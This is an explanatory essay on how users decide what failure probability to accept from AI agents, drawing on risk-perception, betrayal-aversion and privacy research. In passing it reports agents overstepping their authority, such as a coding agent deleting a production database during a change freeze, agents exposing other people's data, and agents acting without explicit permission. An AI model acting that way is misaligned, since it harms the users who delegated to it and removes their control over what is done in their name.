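# How individual users decide how much failure probability to tolerate when delegating to AI agents

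## What it means to accept a failure rate

An AI agent is a system that can take actions for a user, such as sending email, buying goods or changing files, as well as answer questions. Anyone who gives an agent a task accepts some chance that it will fail. The chance people accept seems to depend heavily on the kind of failure they have in mind, and they seem to tolerate a leak of private data far less than any other kind.

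*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) begins with an imagined user, Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord. She approves it with a tap, but hesitates when the same agent offers to write up the notes in her therapy journal. Suppose Maya goes a step further than in the paper and lets the agent answer routine email without showing her. About once a week it gets a date wrong or writes something she has to correct in a second message. This annoys her, but she keeps using it. After most of a year and dozens of these small errors, the agent attaches a page of the journal to a message to her landlord, and she disconnects it that evening.

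Maya may be stricter about the leak than about the wrong dates simply because the leak would harm her far more. Arithmetic can partly show how much of her strictness this explains. Her strictness could still be unreasonable, given that she accepts a risk of death by driving to work every day.

### Leaks and other failures

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task on one's behalf. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define it similarly and point out that the user also hands over much discretion, because a short instruction leaves open how the agent should do the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also include a transfer of responsibility and accountability. Maya can transfer little of either, because she has to face her landlord if her agent sends the journal page.

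A leak occurs when an agent discloses a user's information to someone the user did not mean to receive it. Mittal and colleagues use a somewhat broader category, exposure of information, which also includes other people's data, as when an agent recited the names and reservation times of a business's customers. Wrong answers and unfinished tasks are different kinds of failure. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have misread a date, but nobody learns anything they shouldn't. An agent that leaves a task unfinished hands the work back before it is done.

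Overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised or would have authorised, is harder to distinguish from a leak. An agent that forwards a private file to a stranger unasked has done both, while Maya's agent had permission to write to the landlord and leaked while doing so. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes in July 2025. An agent can also overreach competently. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, introduces the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but still regrets that it acted without explicit permission.

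Leaks also tend to be permanent. Tomašev and colleagues classify sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. A user can rewrite a bad draft in a minute but can't undo what follows from a recipient reading a sent email.

### The break-even rule

A person's tolerance threshold is the highest failure probability at which that person would still delegate a given task. The simplest way to work one out is to treat delegation as a bet. Let v be the value of the help, s the cost of supervising the agent, L the loss if it fails and p the probability that it fails. On average, delegating brings v − s − pL. That is positive, and delegating is worthwhile, as long as

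p < (v − s) / L

Suppose that having one email handled is worth $2 to Maya and that she spends nothing on supervision. She can then tolerate an error that costs her $10 up to a probability of 2/10, or 20%, but a leak that costs her $20,000 only up to 2/20,000, or 1 in 10,000. Her limit for leaks is 2,000 times as strict as her limit for errors, even though her attitude to risk is the same in both cases. A strict limit can therefore be rational. Only the gap between the threshold she applies and the one implied by her own v, s and L needs a psychological explanation. If Maya refused any leak rate above 1 in a million, her limit would be 100 times as strict as those values imply. Dread, the extra weight people give to harms that feel uncontrollable or catastrophic, may explain the difference.

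The idea is much older than AI agents. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman analysed trust as a bet worth placing if the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, divided by the chance that they don't, exceeds the potential loss divided by the potential gain. In one of his cases, a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros committed £200,000 on the basis of a telephone call to free a Norwegian shipowner's vessel from an Amsterdam yard. Coleman's threshold differs slightly from the one above because his gain comes only if the other party proves trustworthy, while in the rule above v arrives either way. With a gain of $2 and a loss of $10, the maximum failure rate is one in six under his formula instead of one in five. With a loss of $20,000, the difference is negligible.

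Coleman also observed that the probability is often the least known of the three quantities. Even the Hambros manager, a banker whose work depended on information about his clients, called his decision an equation "with one unknown quantity". Maya has two unknowns, because she doesn't know how often her agent leaks and can only guess at L, which depends on who reads the page and what they do with it.

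*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, applies the same reasoning to LookOut, an early email agent that read messages and offered to make calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and compared it with a threshold at which acting and not acting had equal expected utility. Because it could also ask the user first, it used two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one. The worse an unwanted action would be, the surer the agent had to be before acting. Users could also set both thresholds themselves, in effect specifying their own tolerance for failure.

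Doctors face a similar three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating at once. A test carries costs and risks of its own but gives the doctor better information, and supervision plays a comparable part for Maya. She pays s in order to make p smaller. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to delegate and how hard to check the result, where each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors and costs more. The break-even rule can take this in. If checking stops a share c of failures before they do harm, the condition becomes

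p < (v − s) / ((1 − c)L)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Maya spends $1 worth of attention checking each message and stops nine leaks in ten. She can then accept an agent that attempts a leak once in 2,000 messages instead of once in 10,000. If she spent the same dollar catching nine in ten of the $10 errors that occur in 5% of messages, she would save only 45 cents per message. So it can make sense to watch an agent closely for leaks and let the small mistakes through.

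Huang and colleagues also show that the best policy can change abruptly. In their model, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the worker does best to delegate always or never, except at an exact tie. An arbitrarily small difference in the ability to check can switch the best choice among manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation. Maya's sudden break with her agent therefore doesn't prove that she panicked, because a small change is enough to alter the best choice for someone near a threshold.

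The rule as stated leaves out what happens if Maya doesn't delegate. People also send private things to the wrong address. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) accounts for this by comparing an agent with a chat system. The agent must match the chat system's reliability plus a margin, which is the extra time and friction the agent involves divided by the expected harm from a failure. If the agent saves time and friction, the margin is negative, so the agent can be the better choice even if it is somewhat less reliable. Strictly, then, p is the additional probability of failure over the alternative. If Maya would misdirect a private page once in 20,000 messages, an agent that does so once in 10,000 adds only 1 in 20,000.

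The same consideration weakens the comparison with driving. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people choose among courses of action, some of whose consequences are risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation, and that a level of risk that is fine for one activity "might seem horrendously high or wonderfully low" elsewhere. Maya may accept the risk of driving because she has no other way to get to work, but she can answer her own email. A stricter limit for the agent is inconsistent only if it stays stricter after accounting for the benefits and the alternatives.

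### How small rates add up

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 actions adds up with regular use. An agent that takes 20 actions a day takes 7,300 a year, so the expected number of leaks is 0.73 a year. If failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^7,300, or about 52%.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the risk of a single car trip may be too low to worry a motorist, but that thinking about a lifetime of driving might persuade more people to buckle up. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* gives the chance of being killed on a given trip as about one in 4 million, the number of trips in a lifetime as about 50,000, and the share of people who die in a car accident as about one in 140. These figures are rough, since the first two imply one in 80. According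 to the research that *Narrative visualizations* reviews, people underestimate cumulative risk on average, though the average may combine one group that underestimates it severely with another that slightly overestimates it.

Slovic and colleagues reviewed evidence that the probability of a hazard influences protective behaviour more than the size of its consequences, and that people are not inclined to protect themselves against very unlikely threats. If users of AI agents behaved like Slovic's motorists, they would ignore the rare leak, and Maya would worry about the weekly errors and not about the journal. Users' supposed strictness about leaks contradicts this prediction, which is a reason to check that the strictness exists before explaining it.

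Benefits add up over a year along with expected losses, so counting a year of actions does not by itself turn a good bet into a bad one. At Maya's break-even point, 7,300 emails bring her $14,600 worth of help, and 0.73 expected leaks at $20,000 each cost her $14,600. The yearly view still matters to a person who could not absorb a $20,000 loss. Coleman's bettor has no aversion to risk, so that person should set a stricter limit than the rule gives. The unit also matters to a developer who wants to turn a tolerance into a reliability target (a maximum failure rate the developer commits to), because a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 actions and roughly even odds of a leak each year describe the same agent at Maya's volume of email.

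Philosophers disagree about whether risks add up. *Normic* theories, roughly, tie the risk of an event to how abnormal it would be instead of how probable. *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* explains that a normic theory permits "checklist reasoning", in which several low risks combine into a risk that is still low. Maya would be reasoning this way if she reviewed each kind of message her agent sends, found each one safe, and concluded that the year was safe. This would mislead her about how many leaks to expect, because the frequency of leaks follows their probability, and small probabilities accumulate over many messages.

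The 52% figure is less robust than the 0.73 because it assumes that leaks are independent. In an analysis of 695 documented incidents, Wang and colleagues found that what a user can see, stop or undo when an agent fails depends critically on how its deployment is configured, and that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. A configuration carries over from one action to the next, so a fault in it can affect several actions. If leaks come in runs of ten because each fault goes unnoticed for a while, the expected number stays at 0.73 a year, but the chance of any leak that year falls to about 7%.

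Or suppose that one user in ten has a set-up that leaks once in 1,000 actions, while the other nine have set-ups that never leak. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the unlucky user can expect about seven leaks a year and is nearly certain to have at least one. If Maya knew that every action carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, one leak in a year would be unremarkable and she would learn nothing from it. But if she might be the unlucky user, one leak shows that she is. Her real rate is then ten times her threshold, and she should disconnect the agent right away.

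### What people say and what they do

Evidence about real thresholds comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they would accept, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. Those choices include whether they leave approval prompts (requests for permission before an action) on and whether they keep using an agent that has leaked data.

The two user studies already mentioned mostly collected stated preferences, and their results differ on how much privacy matters. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users rate the severity of agent failures on a scale from 1 to 5. Exposure of information averaged 4.14, and stopping before the task was done averaged 2.35. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents and found that privacy concern was not associated with wanting a task automated once their model accounted for trust and other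 factors. Evidently, a person can rate a leak as very serious without privacy concern deciding what they delegate. Mittal and colleagues note that their ratings are retrospective and hypothetical, so users could call a leak "extremely serious" without having to give up a useful agent.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of acceptance. Someone who keeps an agent running has accepted its leak rate only if they have some idea what that rate is, and an observer can't tell a user who doesn't know about the leaks from one who doesn't mind them. In the Mittal study, the failures that participants rated as most severe were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice.

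The claims that agents rarely leak information and that users reject even rare leaks both need testing. Users' experience is weak evidence that leaks are rare. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information said they had experienced it, but people can report only the leaks they discover. Severity ratings and privacy concern cannot establish that users reject even rare leaks, because neither measures the highest probability of a leak that users would accept.

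## Why some rare harms are feared more than common ones

Long before AI agents existed, researchers tried to explain why people accept some risks and reject others that do less harm on average. The engineer Chauncey Starr opened the modern debate in 1969 with a study of accident records. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had reached a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so that existing death rates show what people accept. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks from voluntary activities such as skiing that are about 1,000 times as great as those it would tolerate from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

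Starr's factor of 1,000 between accepted voluntary and involuntary risks is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that his curve for involuntary risks had only four points. He had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, without a benefit figure. When they left it out, accepted involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. Starr had reported the third power for both. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them isn't constant. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what risks people accept.

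Voluntariness does not easily explain strictness about leaks, because Maya chose to install her agent, which should make her more lenient, if anything. It better explains strictness in someone whose employer imposes an agent, or someone whose data is in another person's inbox. An experimenter could test this explanation by letting one group choose an agent and assigning another group the same agent with the same leak rate. If both groups set the same limit on leaks, voluntariness has little effect on how strict people are.

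### How psychologists measured dread

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept from 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The 76 participants were drawn from the League of Women Voters in Oregon. Some rated benefits. Others rated the risk of dying, giving the least risky item a 10 and scaling the rest in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then said whether each present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. Dividing the perceived risk by that number gave the acceptable level, so an activity rated 50 that should be five times safer had an acceptable risk of 10.

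The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or diligence can avert it, and whether it is new. The other three covered whether it kills one person at a time or many, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

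Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, hazards that seem voluntary to people also tend to seem controllable and well known. Researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations, and found two, which they came to call "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) presented a similar map for 81 hazards. According to a review by Slovic and colleagues, dread matters most to laypeople. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier they think it is and the more they want the risk reduced and regulated. Experts' risk ratings follow expected annual deaths much more closely.

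People's strictness about nuclear power may reflect the number of deaths they expected, rather than dread alone. *Rating the Risks*, an early report from the same research programme, also gives people's estimates of deaths in a disastrous year. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official reactor study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths should want a stricter limit than someone who expects 3,300, with or without dread, because they have different values of L in the break-even rule. Similarly, one would need to know how much harm Maya thinks a leak would do her before attributing her strictness to dread.

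Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 and analysed the answers of 75 Americans. Their ranking of the 30 risks was close to the 1978 ranking (correlation 0.83), and two factors again explained most of the variation in the nine scales. Voluntariness and control had belonged mainly to the unknown factor in 1978, but in 2013 lack of control belonged to dread, and involuntariness was split almost evenly between the two factors. "Dread" therefore refers to a somewhat different cluster of ratings from study to study, and anyone who claims that dread explains something should specify which ratings they mean.

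A second difference, which matters more for tolerance thresholds, is that dread in the 2013 data predicted how risky an activity seemed but did not significantly predict the level of risk that participants found acceptable. The unknown factor did predict the acceptable level, which was lower for more unknown risks. Together, the two factors explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk. These results are limited because only 75 people rated 30 activities, and because the acceptable level is itself calculated from perceived risk. Still, people can feel that a hazard is riskier without demanding a lower rate of it.

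Both studies concerned death, so applying them to leaks is an inference. Participants who rated risk were told to consider the chance of dying. A leak of a therapy journal can't sensibly be rated for how many people it kills at once or how likely it is to be fatal. If the scales are adapted, a leak from one person's agent looks more like an unknown risk than a dread risk, because it is new, the victim may not notice it, and the harm may come months later. It affects one user at a time, so it isn't catastrophic in the original sense, although a fault that exposed millions of users would be. Lack of control is the best reason to put it near the dread end.

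If dread drives strictness, people should set different limits for two leaks they expect to be equally harmful. Maya might dread the exposure of her journal more than the theft of a card number, even if she would pay the same amount to prevent either. If she set the same limit for both, expected harm alone could explain her strictness. If the unknown factor drives strictness, she should relax her limit once she has a trustworthy figure for the leak rate. The unknown factor overlaps with ambiguity, in which people know that a bad outcome is possible but not how probable it is.

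The maps also plot hazards by ratings averaged over many people, so their patterns may not hold for any one person. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map". They cite a study that sorted people into types, including some who focused mainly on benefits and others who focused mainly on risks. A designer who assumed every user dreads leaks equally would misjudge many of them.

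### Driving after September 11

People can rate a risk as frightening without changing what they do. The best-known evidence that dread changes behaviour comes from road deaths after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans avoided flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of earlier years and estimated about 350 additional deaths, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and put the total at about 1,500.

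Other researchers dispute both the number and the cause. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, time trends and other factors and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Su and colleagues (2009) argued that the evidence for a national shift from planes to cars was weak. They located the rise in road deaths in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and attributed it to stress and impaired driving. Some people who did switch to driving may have done so to avoid the new airport queues.

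López-Rousseau found that Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, but found no increase in road traffic or road deaths. Whether avoiding a dreaded risk leads to more deaths therefore depends on what people do instead. If dread drives users' decisions, some will stop using an agent after a leak even if they send private pages to the wrong people just as often by hand. If those who quit switch only to methods that leak less, the break-even rule explains their behaviour equally well.

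Publicity about a failure may affect users' tolerance as much as the failure itself. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued that risks experts consider minor can cause strong public concern because hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes. If this is right, users should become stricter after a widely reported leak, even if their own agents are no more likely to leak than before. It would be evidence against this explanation if users tolerated the same failure probability throughout a burst of news coverage. Stricter limits would be harder to interpret, since users may also have learned something true about the product from the news.

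### When the protector does the harm

Koehler and Gershoff (2003) proposed a different mechanism, arguing that people object especially strongly when something that is supposed to protect them causes the harm. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes Koehler and Gershoff's main example, in which participants chose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. In the first car, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2%. In the second it was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the air bag would deploy with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

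The second car is almost twice as safe, with a total risk of 1.01%. Yet most of Koehler and Gershoff's participants chose the more dangerous product in choices like this one, including ones about smoke alarms and vaccines. Most chose the safer product when an ordinary risk of the same size replaced the betrayal risk.

To see how strong this preference is, suppose a death caused by the air bag counts k times as much as any other death. The first car is then the better choice only if 1 + 0.01k is greater than 2, so k must be more than 100. If Maya weighted betrayal by her agent in the same way, her limit for leaks would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. It would be odd, though, if people applied a fixed factor of 100. They may have rejected the option with the disturbing feature without paying much attention to the numbers, in which case other percentages would imply quite a different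 factor.

Experiments with money find a much smaller effect. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe one by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which participants could keep $10 or take a chance on receiving either $15 or $8. Someone indifferent to risk would take the chance if the probability of $15 were at least 2/7, or 29%. Participants required 37% on average when a lottery settled the outcome, and 54% when it depended on whether a stranger proved trustworthy. They therefore accepted up to a 63% chance of the bad outcome from a lottery and 46% from a person. This difference is far smaller than a factor of 100, and a later study only partly replicated it. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments across six countries in which people were generally less willing to take a risk when its source was another person.

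Averages hide large differences between people. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students set the minimum probability of success they would accept in two versions of a game, one decided by another person and one by chance. About 45% demanded better odds from a person, 23% made no distinction, and 32% demanded better odds from chance. The average gap was only four percentage points. People who answer slightly inconsistently will fall into one of the unequal groups by accident, so the share with a stable aversion to betrayal may be smaller than 45%. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey experiment with 888 US residents, over a third of whom had betrayal-averse preferences. The aversion lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%.

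The effect also weakens when something dampens people's emotional response. In five studies, *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) found that people chose the safer product more often under such conditions, for example when the product failed to act instead of doing the harm, when they saw the risks displayed visually, or when they chose on behalf of someone else.

An air bag's purpose is to protect people, whereas Maya uses her email agent to write messages and requires it to keep her secrets while doing so. Betrayal aversion should therefore be strongest for an agent sold to protect privacy, such as one that screens her mail for fraud. It should also make people tolerate a lower probability of the agent sending out a page than of it failing to stop a thief from taking one. If users set the same limit for both, with the same page and the same consequences, betrayal aversion has no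 effect on the limit. An agent is also neither the stranger with a choice nor the lottery in the money experiments, though users who think of a leak as a malfunction may treat it more like the lottery.

### How people treat small probabilities

Dread and betrayal concern the kind of harm. People also treat small probabilities strangely whatever the harm is. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that people choose as if they had replaced each probability with a decision weight. In their 1992 version of the theory, the weight for a loss of probability p is

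w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

People give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%, and a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of about 0.17%, which is 17 times the actual probability.

By the break-even rule, Maya should now delegate as long as the weight on a leak, rather than its probability, is below 1 in 10,000. The formula gives that weight to a probability of about 1 in 630,000, so her limit is 63 times as strict as before, even without any dread or sense of betrayal. Her limit for a $10 error falls only from 20% to 13%. Ordinary probability weighting could therefore make people look unusually strict about leaks simply because leaks are rarer and cost more than errors.

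However, this calculation extends the formula beyond the data behind it. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from gambles with probabilities of 1% or more, and they had warned in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. A better test would compare a leak with another rare and expensive failure, such as a payment to the wrong account that costs $20,000 and can't be recovered. Probability weighting implies the same limit for both, so a stricter limit for the leak would need another explanation.

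The formula also gives extra weight to removing a risk altogether. Cutting Maya's risk from 1 in 10,000 to zero reduces the decision weight about 1.6 times as much as cutting it from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, although both cuts prevent the same expected number of leaks. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) found a strong version of this effect in a survey about household insecticide. Parents would pay $2.38 extra per bottle to reduce poisonings from 15 to 5 per 10,000 bottles, and $8.09 to eliminate them, although an amount proportional to the poisonings avoided would have been about $3.57. Users who feel this way about leaks would pay much more for a promise of "never" than for a very low rate, provided they believed the promise.

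The legal scholar Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for cases in which strong emotion draws people's attention to an outcome and they hardly respond to its probability. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports an experiment in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

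If leaks are like shocks, Maya would be nearly as reluctant to use an agent that leaks once in a million messages as one that leaks once in a thousand. A developer who spent years getting from the higher rate to the lower one would have done little to reduce her reluctance. An experiment could easily test this prediction by showing different groups different leak rates. If acceptance rose steeply as the rate fell, the prediction would be wrong. The experiment should use a leak that people fear, because they should be less likely to neglect probability when they regard the leak as a $20 nuisance.

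All this describes people who read the probability. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) compared them with people who had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled. This is partly because people take few samples. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. People who learn from experience also tend to give recent outcomes more weight.

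Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and it may explain why motorists ignore the small risk of each trip. They know driving from experience, whereas most people know about agent leaks from reading about them. At her break-even leak rate, Maya has roughly even odds of going a year without a leak. She might start out strict and relax without learning anything reassuring about the true rate, then become strict again when her journal is leaked.

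This account would be weakened if newcomers and long-standing users who have never seen a leak were equally strict. However, long-standing users may be more relaxed because those most worried about leaks quit early. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem.

### Psychometric studies of AI

Psychologists have begun to apply these methods to AI, although mostly to its effects on society. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do in the next decade, such as creating jobs or treating humans as a threat. Each person judged 15 of the statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Across the statements, average perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value. Perceived benefit was the stronger predictor,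 and expected likelihood had no significant relation to value.

I think that last result only superficially resembles probability neglect. A person can reasonably call an outcome bad whether or not it is likely. Probability matters when the person has to decide whether to risk the outcome, and the survey did not include that question. The heavy weight on benefit is more informative, since it suggests people don't judge AI by its dangers alone.

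A follow-up study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. This looks like the old gap over nuclear power, but the nuclear researchers could compare ratings with estimates of annual deaths. Nobody has comparable estimates for the future of AI, so the gap over AI doesn't show which group is mistaken.

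Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of cloud computing, which is closer to Maya's situation because it concerns stored data. In that study, experts had a more detailed view of data security, while members of the public were more likely to feel a generalised dread of unfamiliar or abstract threats. But neither of the two German surveys included ratings of the scenarios for dread, control or voluntariness, so they can't show where a leak belongs on the map that Slovic and colleagues drew. That would take a survey in which users rated a leaked journal page, a wrong date, a mistaken payment and a deleted file on the same scales.

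### Whether dread tracks something real

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether these patterns are mistakes. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to rare but salient risks and to harms caused by action rather than inaction, and puts too little effort into reducing voluntary risks such as cars and diet. Slovic and colleagues are more sympathetic to laypeople. They point out that laypeople can estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked to, but that when asked about "risk", people also consider factors that an annual death count omits by design, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

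Counting only the harm an accident causes leaves out what it reveals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, yet it transformed the industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that this was partly because accidents provide information about future trouble. A data leak by an AI agent can also provide such information if it exposes a faulty configuration, so a strong reaction to a first leak makes sense.

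Irreversibility can also justify a stricter limit, even for someone who feels no dread. Suppose Maya is deciding, once, whether to give her agent the whole archive of her journals. She thinks it equally likely that the agent is safe or that it has a 1% chance of leaking the archive. If a leak would mean a $20,000 loss, the expected cost is $100, so under the break-even rule she should share the archive if the help is worth more than $100. But suppose she can't take the archive back once she has shared it, and she will learn from a test next month which kind of agent she has. If she waits, she can share it only if the agent proves safe. Ignoring the month of help she would lose by waiting, sharing now is better only if the help is worth more than $200. The required benefit doubles because the decision is permanent and she can learn more before making it.

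The case for betrayal aversion is more mixed. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, suggest that avoiding a safety product that might betray its user may be sensible. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with betrayal-averse members had more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. Aimone and colleagues attribute this to the trusted players, who betrayed more often when they knew the other side would never find out. By analogy, users who abandon leaky agents may give developers a reason to prevent leaks. Choosing a car with a 2% risk of death over one with a 1.01% risk is harder to defend, since the buyer bears nearly twice the danger and the manufacturer may never learn the reason for the choice.

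These considerations don't justify unlimited strictness. Shame, permanence and the warning value of a leak all add to the loss, and Maya can include them in L. If her $20,000 already covers them, tightening her limit again would count them twice. To separate dread from loss, an experimenter therefore has to ask how much a leak would cost, including these factors, before asking how often the person would accept one.

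## How people weigh privacy against convenience

Maya can't work out her limit for leaks without knowing how much a leak would harm her, and few people have a figure in mind for the harm of having their journal exposed. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to find out how people value their information. Many start from the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose information when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss of privacy.

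### The privacy calculus

Laufer and Wolfe described the idea in 1977, when disclosure mostly meant telling another person something or filling in a form. In 1999 Culnan and Armstrong applied it to companies and their customers. They found that people who worried about privacy were less willing to let a company profile them, but this difference disappeared when the company told customers it would handle their data fairly.

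Dinev and Hart turned the theory into a statistical model in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006). They surveyed 369 people about their beliefs and their willingness to give personal information to websites. They expected perceived risk and privacy concern to make people less willing, and trust in the internet and interest in what it offers to make them more willing. They estimated how strongly each belief was associated with willingness, and found that privacy concern reduced willingness but that trust and interest together could outweigh it. In *Privacy calculus model in e-commerce* (2006), Dinev, Bellotto and colleagues compared a similar set of opposing beliefs in Italy and the United States, and argued that culture affects these beliefs.

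In principle, the privacy calculus is the break-even rule with interest in place of v and perceived risk in place of pL. But respondents rate their agreement with statements, and a rating of "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its size. Maya might rate her journal and her calendar as equally risky, the journal because a leak would be terrible and the calendar because small details often leak. Researchers can't recover a tolerance threshold from such answers. Beke et al., in *Consumers' Privacy Calculus*, also criticize the usual measures of privacy concern for largely ignoring benefits and not accounting for how probable people think the consequences are.

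These models also predict what people intend to disclose, which can differ from what they actually disclose. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) asked people what information they would be willing to provide, and weeks later had a market researcher request it. People disclosed considerably more than they had said they would.

### The privacy paradox

The *privacy paradox*, which got its name from the paper by Norberg and her co-authors, is the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they give up their data. Solove (2021) reviews many examples in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. In one survey, 87.5% of people with strong concerns about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. In another, by Strahilevitz and Kugler, respondents rated the intrusiveness of Gmail's automated email scanning at 7.63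 out of 10 on average, but only about 35% would pay for a service without it. The median amount those people would pay was $15 a year.

In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (2012), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let participants make a real purchase of a DVD from one of two online stores. One store asked for date of birth and monthly income, and the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. When the store that asked for income was one euro cheaper, almost all buyers chose it. When prices were equal, buyers split evenly.

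Some commentators conclude that people don't value privacy much, whatever they say in surveys. Others attribute the gap between what people say and do to distortions such as present bias, the tendency to give immediate consequences too much weight. Solove argues that the two kinds of evidence don't conflict. In surveys, people say how much they value privacy in general, but when they buy something, they judge the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient. The DVD buyers may have valued privacy highly and still thought that a German store, bound by European data protection law, was unlikely to do anything harmful with information about their income. On this view, Maya can say in a survey that she is very concerned about privacy and then connect her calendar to an agent without contradicting herself.

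Almost any disclosure can be explained afterwards by supposing that the person saw little risk in it, so Solove's argument needs evidence about the risks people perceived. The best evidence he cites is Tufekci's study of social media profiles. The odds that a man listed his phone number were three times those for a woman, even after Tufekci controlled for general privacy concern. We would expect this difference if women had more reason to fear unwanted contact and people were responding to specific risks. The DVD study provides no similar evidence about perceived risk.

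Solove also argues that resignation is rational. Nobody can find out how thousands of organisations will combine and analyse personal data over the years, so people who stop trying to manage it may still care about their privacy. Someone who assumes that data brokers already have her address adds little to her risk by giving it to an agent. Resignation should therefore raise the failure probability people tolerate for information they think is already in circulation, but have much less effect on what they tolerate for a journal nobody else has read.

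*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) attributes the privacy paradox to ignorance of the risks and tries to distinguish this from temptation. People who expect to be tempted should want to commit to privacy in advance, while people unsure of the risks should want to keep their options open. Cofone offered 357 participants a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it couldn't. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website. The vouchers arrived on the same day either way.

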